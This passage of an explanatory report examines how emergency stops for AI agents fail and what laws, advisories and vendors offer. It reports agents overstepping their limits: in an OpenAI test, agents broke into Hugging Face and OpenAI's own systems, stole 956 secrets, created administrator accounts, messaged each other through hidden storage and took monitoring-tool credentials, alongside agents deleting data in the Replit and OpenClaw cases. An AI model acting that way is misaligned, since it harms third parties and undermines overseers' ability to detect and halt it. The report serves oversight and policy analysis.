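OpenAI's alert on July 19, six days after the lockout, was about a different problem. Agents running another internal model were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI compared credentials with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

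Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the first stop. Responders needed some of that time to work out what the alert meant, so the delay doesn't measure how fast OpenAI's stop mechanism works.

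Stopping the runs would also have left the agents' access in place. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25 but did not find the last version from the same family until July 29. The full shutdown took ten days from the alert, mostly because responders had to find everything that needed to be stopped.

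The evidence for this timeline is better than for the other two agent incidents, but much of it comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Wijk and colleagues covered June 26 to July 13 and didn't investigate OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for events from July 19 onwards. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual agent actions. They explain in the full report (METR, 2026) that they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and that these agents made errors.

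### How long to investigate before stopping

OpenAI has since set a time limit for investigating alerts. Software monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, though they can stop it sooner. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

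The rule requires a pause when there is uncertainty. If it had applied on July 19 and the first alert had triggered it, responders would have had to pause the activity by 12:33. OpenAI's timeline lists the agents' theft of the stored secrets at 14:43.

The rule might have made less difference on June 27. Responders had an explanation for activity that looked like hacking, because the run was a test of hacking ability. If they had classed the alert as a false alarm, the rule would have let the run continue. A rule about uncertainty doesn't help when responders are confident and wrong, so OpenAI also has to define which behaviour is out of bounds even in a hacking test. It is developing criteria for this, including for unauthorised communication between agents.

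OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it made this assessment, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in its report. A company can make a monitor sensitive enough to catch almost any past incident, but the monitor will then raise more false alarms, which staff may learn to dismiss. Even if the claim is right, an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on June 27.

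Thirty minutes may also be too long for some systems. The 40 agents in the earlier example would start 14,400 calls in that time. Pausing an evaluation usually does little harm, so OpenAI could set a shorter limit there. A company whose agents are halfway through moving customer records has more reason to investigate before pausing them.

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders on US stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) reports that the unwanted trading lasted about 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned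 and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, so staff looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). If the loss had built up evenly, stopping after 30 minutes would still have meant losing about $307 million.

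### Which step failed

The table sorts the failures by step. Knight's software was not an AI agent, but the same steps apply to it.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Deliver | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Failed: Lemkin found the deletion afterwards | Worked: he ordered the freeze in advance | Probably worked: the agent later cited the order | Failed: the freeze relied on the model |
| OpenClaw | Worked, but only after deletions had begun | Worked | Unclear | Failed by phone, worked at the machine |
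| OpenAI | Failed: it missed the attack on Hugging Face | Failed on June 27 | Slow: the shutdown took until July 29 to reach every version | Worked on July 5, until OpenAI restarted the evaluations |
| Knight | Failed: staff didn't act on the emails | Slow: staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | No halt to deliver | No procedure for halting the system |

Each failure needs a different fix. Yue was already watching the deletions, so a better monitor wouldn't have helped her. OpenAI's staff chose not to use a halt button on June 27, and a better one would have made no difference. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin's data even though nobody noticed the deletion in time.

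All four steps must work for the agent to stop in time, so improving only the halt has a limited effect. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the agent stops in time in about 66% of emergencies (0.9⁴). Making delivery and enforcement perfect raises this to 81% (0.9²), and the remaining failures all happen before anyone presses the button.

The steps may not be independent in practice, because an agent that gains administrator access might be able to interfere with both the monitor and the halt. On July 19, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. OpenAI now recommends that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting harm not depend on one another.

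### How often stops fail

These cases can't show how often stops fail, because nobody knows how many stops people attempt or what share of the failures become public. If k failures are public, N is the number of attempted stops, and q is the share of failures that become public, the failure rate is roughly

k / (q × N).

For example, suppose one failure in 100 becomes public. Three public failures would then imply 300 in total. The same public record would fit a failure rate of 1% if people had tried to stop agents 30,000 times, or 0.01% if they had tried three million times.

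The cases that become public are also unusual. Lemkin was already posting about his trial, and Yue's job made her mistake newsworthy. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Users have little reason to report an agent that stopped when told to, and they can't report damage they never notice. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than it appears from the news.

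The source of a report also affects which failures it can reveal. Users usually start posting when they notice something, so their posts contain little about missed warnings. OpenAI and the SEC could report the unheeded alert and the 97 emails because they had access to internal records. Similar warnings may have preceded other incidents without anyone outside the company learning of them.

Incident catalogues don't solve these problems, because they are often compiled from news reports. The AI Incident Database lists five reports for the Replit case, so anyone counting reports instead of incidents would count it five times. The OECD labels its summary of the OpenClaw case as AI-generated. Such catalogues are useful for finding kinds of failure to test for, but calculating a failure rate also requires records of the stops that worked. Usually only the companies that run the agents or supply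 the software could keep those records.

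## What laws ask for and what organisations have

Most of the laws, bills and official advice so far require only that someone be able to stop the system. A law could also require companies to test their stops before an emergency, or even to keep records of them. Some of the existing measures apply to a developer's model, which thousands of customers may share, and others apply to the agents that one organisation runs.

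### Stopping a model and stopping an agent

The company with the customer database probably doesn't run its own language model. Its harness sends each request to a developer's servers, which run the model (a step called inference) and return the reply. If the developer stops inference, the tidying agent can't propose another merge, and every other agent that uses the model stops too, whoever owns it. If the company instead refuses its own agents' tool calls, only those agents stop.

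When a developer shuts down a model, this also stops agents using it that a company has lost track of, such as a forgotten copy on a laptop. Like other halts, the shutdown doesn't cancel jobs already queued, and the company may have to deal with those without warning.

A developer also can't stop copies of the model that it doesn't run. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and says "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, compares a universal switch to shutting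 down the internet globally. He advises organisations to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The duty depends mainly on what the system is for, so it would probably cover an agent that shortlists job applicants but not the tidying agent, even though the tidying agent could delete every customer account.

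Article 14 sets no time limit and doesn't mention testing. But Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them and to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. A provider therefore ought to test the stop. The Act doesn't specify how many times to test it, or whether someone must press the button while an action is under way.

The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

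### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets out a shutdown duty in detail. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring certain companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
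- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A business that builds someone else's model into its own product could be covered if it earned that much, but a company that only uses agents internally would not be.

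The department could order a company to use any of these abilities once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The others require no damage: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, which includes a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission. The department could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but not solely because it predicted that an incident was likely.

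Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and the government would have no switch of its own. The company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had done so, but the bill sets no limit in minutes or hours. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection, operating data or other forensic evidence. This is better than accepting a status display, but the bill requires no check until after a real emergency.

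The bill doesn't require a company to demonstrate a shutdown beforehand. The department could investigate by demanding documents and testimony, and it would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that first learned during an emergency that its switch didn't work might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it within that time.

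Where penalties do apply, they reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger penalty is roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might accept that for a few days if it thought the order was wrong.

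None of the four abilities covers work that an agent has already queued on someone else's system. However, a company under an emergency order would have to notify users of the order where practicable and explain how it might affect them. A notice that the model was about to stop would at least give the company with the database a reason to check its queue.

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. Anadolu Agency reports that companies would have to maintain the ability to do some of these. But the text itself only requires the department to consider them, so companies might end up with no option between suspending some accounts and ending everyone's access.

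### Incidents during testing

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) gives two reasons. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

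OpenAI's critics could use the bill's definitions to answer the first point. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, must take place "in a controlled environment", and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and this argument doesn't address the unreleased model.

The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so its drafters couldn't have considered the attack when they wrote the exception for tests. The exception may have seemed a sensible way to let companies provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting it to the government.

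The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would avoid this gap. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That threshold is high, but the secretary could act before an incident, whereas the Kill Switch Act's emergency power requires one to have occurred already.

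### Other proposals, and what has become of them

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's concern that the requirement is so broad that it could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

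The objection blocked a shortcut and was not a vote against kill switches. Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House. But there was little sign that Congress would act quickly. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected none of the AI bills before them to move.

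The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for discovering and controlling the AI agents that organisations run. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the guidelines would cover how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. An organisation needs this information to halt its agents, since it can't stop one it doesn't know about.

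Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, lists a system's ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down as one of its criteria for superintelligence. Applying that criterion would require a reliable test that can distinguish a model that resists an instruction to stop from one that misses the instruction.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed an executive order asking experts for recommendations, including on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the recommendations are also to cover independent checks of whether the shutoffs work. This goes further than the Kill Switch Act, which requires a check only after an emergency, but a request for recommendations doesn't require developers to build or test anything.

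A later federal law could also prevent California from acting on the advice. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits, and an independent check of a shutoff might count as such an audit. A revised outline from November by Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

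The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. His chances may improve then, because Democrats will control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking leader. But as of December 4, Congress had not agreed on what a final law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

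### Cutting an agent off from its model

Interim advice published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on August 20, 2026, says organisations that build or run agents should make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this includes restricting an agent's network access and, when necessary, its communications with the infrastructure that runs its model.

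A network administrator can stall an agent by using a firewall rule to block traffic between its harness and the model, because the harness can't take another step without a reply. This works even if the harness hasn't responded to any stop command, and one rule can cover all the harnesses on a company's network. The harnesses keep running, so responders can read their logs to see what each agent was doing.

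A firewall rule that blocks the model service doesn't stop tool calls that arrived in the model's last reply, or scripts that are already running. A harness may also switch to another developer's model when the first doesn't respond. This feature keeps agents working through outages, but during a halt it would restart the loop, so the rule has to cover every model service the harness can use.

The NCSC also recommends separating the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible. If an agent and its model run on the same machine, there may be no network link for a firewall to block. Separation may also make it harder for an agent to interfere with the control. The NCSC warns that agents can find weaknesses in the technical controls around them, and tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework.

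Several other recommendations would make a halt more precise. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to its task. Named people should be responsible for the agents and able to intervene. All of this is advice, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

### Ability, test and deadline

A requirement to be able to stop a system is easy to meet on paper. If the requirement sets a deadline, a company can fail it by stopping the system too slowly, and a test shows whether the company would stop it in time. The table compares the texts on deadlines and tests.

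| Text | What someone must be able to stop | Test of the stop | Deadline for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system | Follows from the general testing duty in Article 9 | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A large company's AI system | Audit after an emergency order | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | An advanced model sold in the US | None in Kennedy's description | None in Kennedy's description |
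| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | An organisation's agents | Left to NIST | Left to NIST |
| California's executive order | The most advanced models | Experts to recommend independent checks | None reported |
| NCSC advice | An organisation's agents | None reported | "Immediately" |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is more specific than any of these. Legislators have reason to avoid a single time limit, because a safe stop may take a second for a chatbot and an hour for a database migration. They could instead require each company to state how long its stop takes, measured until the agent's last action has taken effect, and to show the results of its drills.

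### How many organisations have a tested stop

Few organisations seem to have a tested emergency stop. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, published in July 2026 by the data security software company Kiteworks, 79% worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

If the 459 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, but other problems matter more. Kiteworks benefits if customers worry about their controls. Respondents described their own organisations, and some may not have known what another team had tested. The question also combined several conditions, so an organisation with a good halt that nobody had tested counted the same as one with no halt.

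Kiteworks had forecast that 60% of organisations would lack a tested shutdown in 2026, and the survey result was worse. This shows only that the forecast was too optimistic, though ITPro presents it as a widening gap. To establish that the gap was widening, Kiteworks would need to have asked the same question in an earlier year.

The 21% who reported a tested shutdown may not be much better protected than the rest, because one successful drill on an idle agent would qualify as a test. Researchers would learn more by asking how long the last drill took, what the agents were doing at the time and whether anyone checked for later effects.

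The Kill Switch Act would do little for these organisations, since most of them only use models that other companies develop. If a developer shut down its model, the agents that run on it would stop, but the organisations using them would gain no control of their own. The NCSC's advice and the guidelines that NIST would write are closer to what they need.

### What they can buy

Organisations can buy parts of an emergency stop system from vendors. Nvidia launched Sentry on September 28, 2026, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. A hardware control should be harder for an agent to switch off than a setting in its own harness. But it would still have to detect that the agent had left its boundaries, and an agent could merge the wrong customer records without leaving them.

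Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications, can support a stop based on identity. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that organisations list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity. An administrator can then use Bedrock's existing controls to limit what an agent can reach or revoke its access. As with other revocations, the agent's loop keeps running.

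Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests giving agents credentials that expire and sending their calls through a gateway that checks for sudden bursts of calls, unusually large data transfers or repeated refusals. The gateway might detect a runaway agent sooner than a person would, but an agent that deletes records at its normal pace would not trigger an alarm based on call rate.

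These descriptions come from vendors and practitioners, and IT Brew cites no independent test of any of the products. A buyer could test a product with the same drills a company would use to test its own emergency stop.

Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a mandatory kill switch would let organisations rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims. That would be an improvement, but developers would have to let customers or auditors test the switch before an emergency. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor Kennedy's description of his bill includes such a requirement.

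### What a halt disrupts

A broad halt also stops work that people depend on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the workflows built on it could fail overnight. He thinks the switch could cause economic harm if someone used it too readily or without clear standards. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most, because many of them depend on the same few models and can't afford alternatives. The harm might not be only financial, as in Paul's example of software that checks prescriptions.

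A mistaken government order could last for days. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, with the order in force throughout. If the department didn't answer, the request would fail, and the company could then continue its challenge only in court.

Halting fewer agents reduces the disruption, but the halt may then miss the agent at fault. Suppose that stopping all the company's agents would cost $50,000 in delayed invoices and other lost work, while stopping only the tidying agent would cost $2,000. A real fault would cause $500,000 of damage if nobody stopped it. The employee who sees something odd suspects the tidying agent but thinks there is a 30% chance that, if there is a fault, it lies in another agent. If p is the probability that there is a fault at all, the two halts are worth,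 in dollars,

global halt: 500,000p − 50,000

narrow halt: 0.7 × 500,000p − 2,000.

The narrow halt is worth using once p exceeds about 0.6%, so the employee can use it on a slight suspicion. The global halt is worth using above 10% and is better than the narrow halt above 32%. The employee could also start with the narrow halt and widen it if the trouble continued, but the fault would do more damage in the meantime.

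The advantage of the narrow halt depends on each agent already having its own identity and someone already having the authority to act. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have that authority when the AI is part of a larger software product. Gulf News recommends that technical teams, who know how to disconnect a system, and business teams, who know what the interruption would affect, agree in advance on who can stop the agents and who can approve a restart.

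Companies can also prepare for the loss of a model. Guccione recommends listing where models support important processes, which providers those processes rely on and what data they use. Barlet advises companies to avoid depending on one provider where they can. For invoicing, the fallback could be a second model, or a person with a spreadsheet who sends only the urgent invoices.

But a fallback can undo a halt. If the tidying agent is merging the wrong people's records because its instructions are faulty, a second model with the same instructions may make the same mistake. The Kill Switch Act mentions moving work to an earlier version of the system, which could share the fault that led to the shutdown. A company therefore needs separate procedures for outages and halts. During a provider's outage, agents switch models automatically. After a halt, they stay off until someone has found the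 cause.

Rehearsals can show whether staff and software follow the right procedure. The company could test a copy of its systems by blocking access to its main model for an hour and checking whether invoices still go out. It could then rehearse a halt the same way and check that no agent restarts on the second model.
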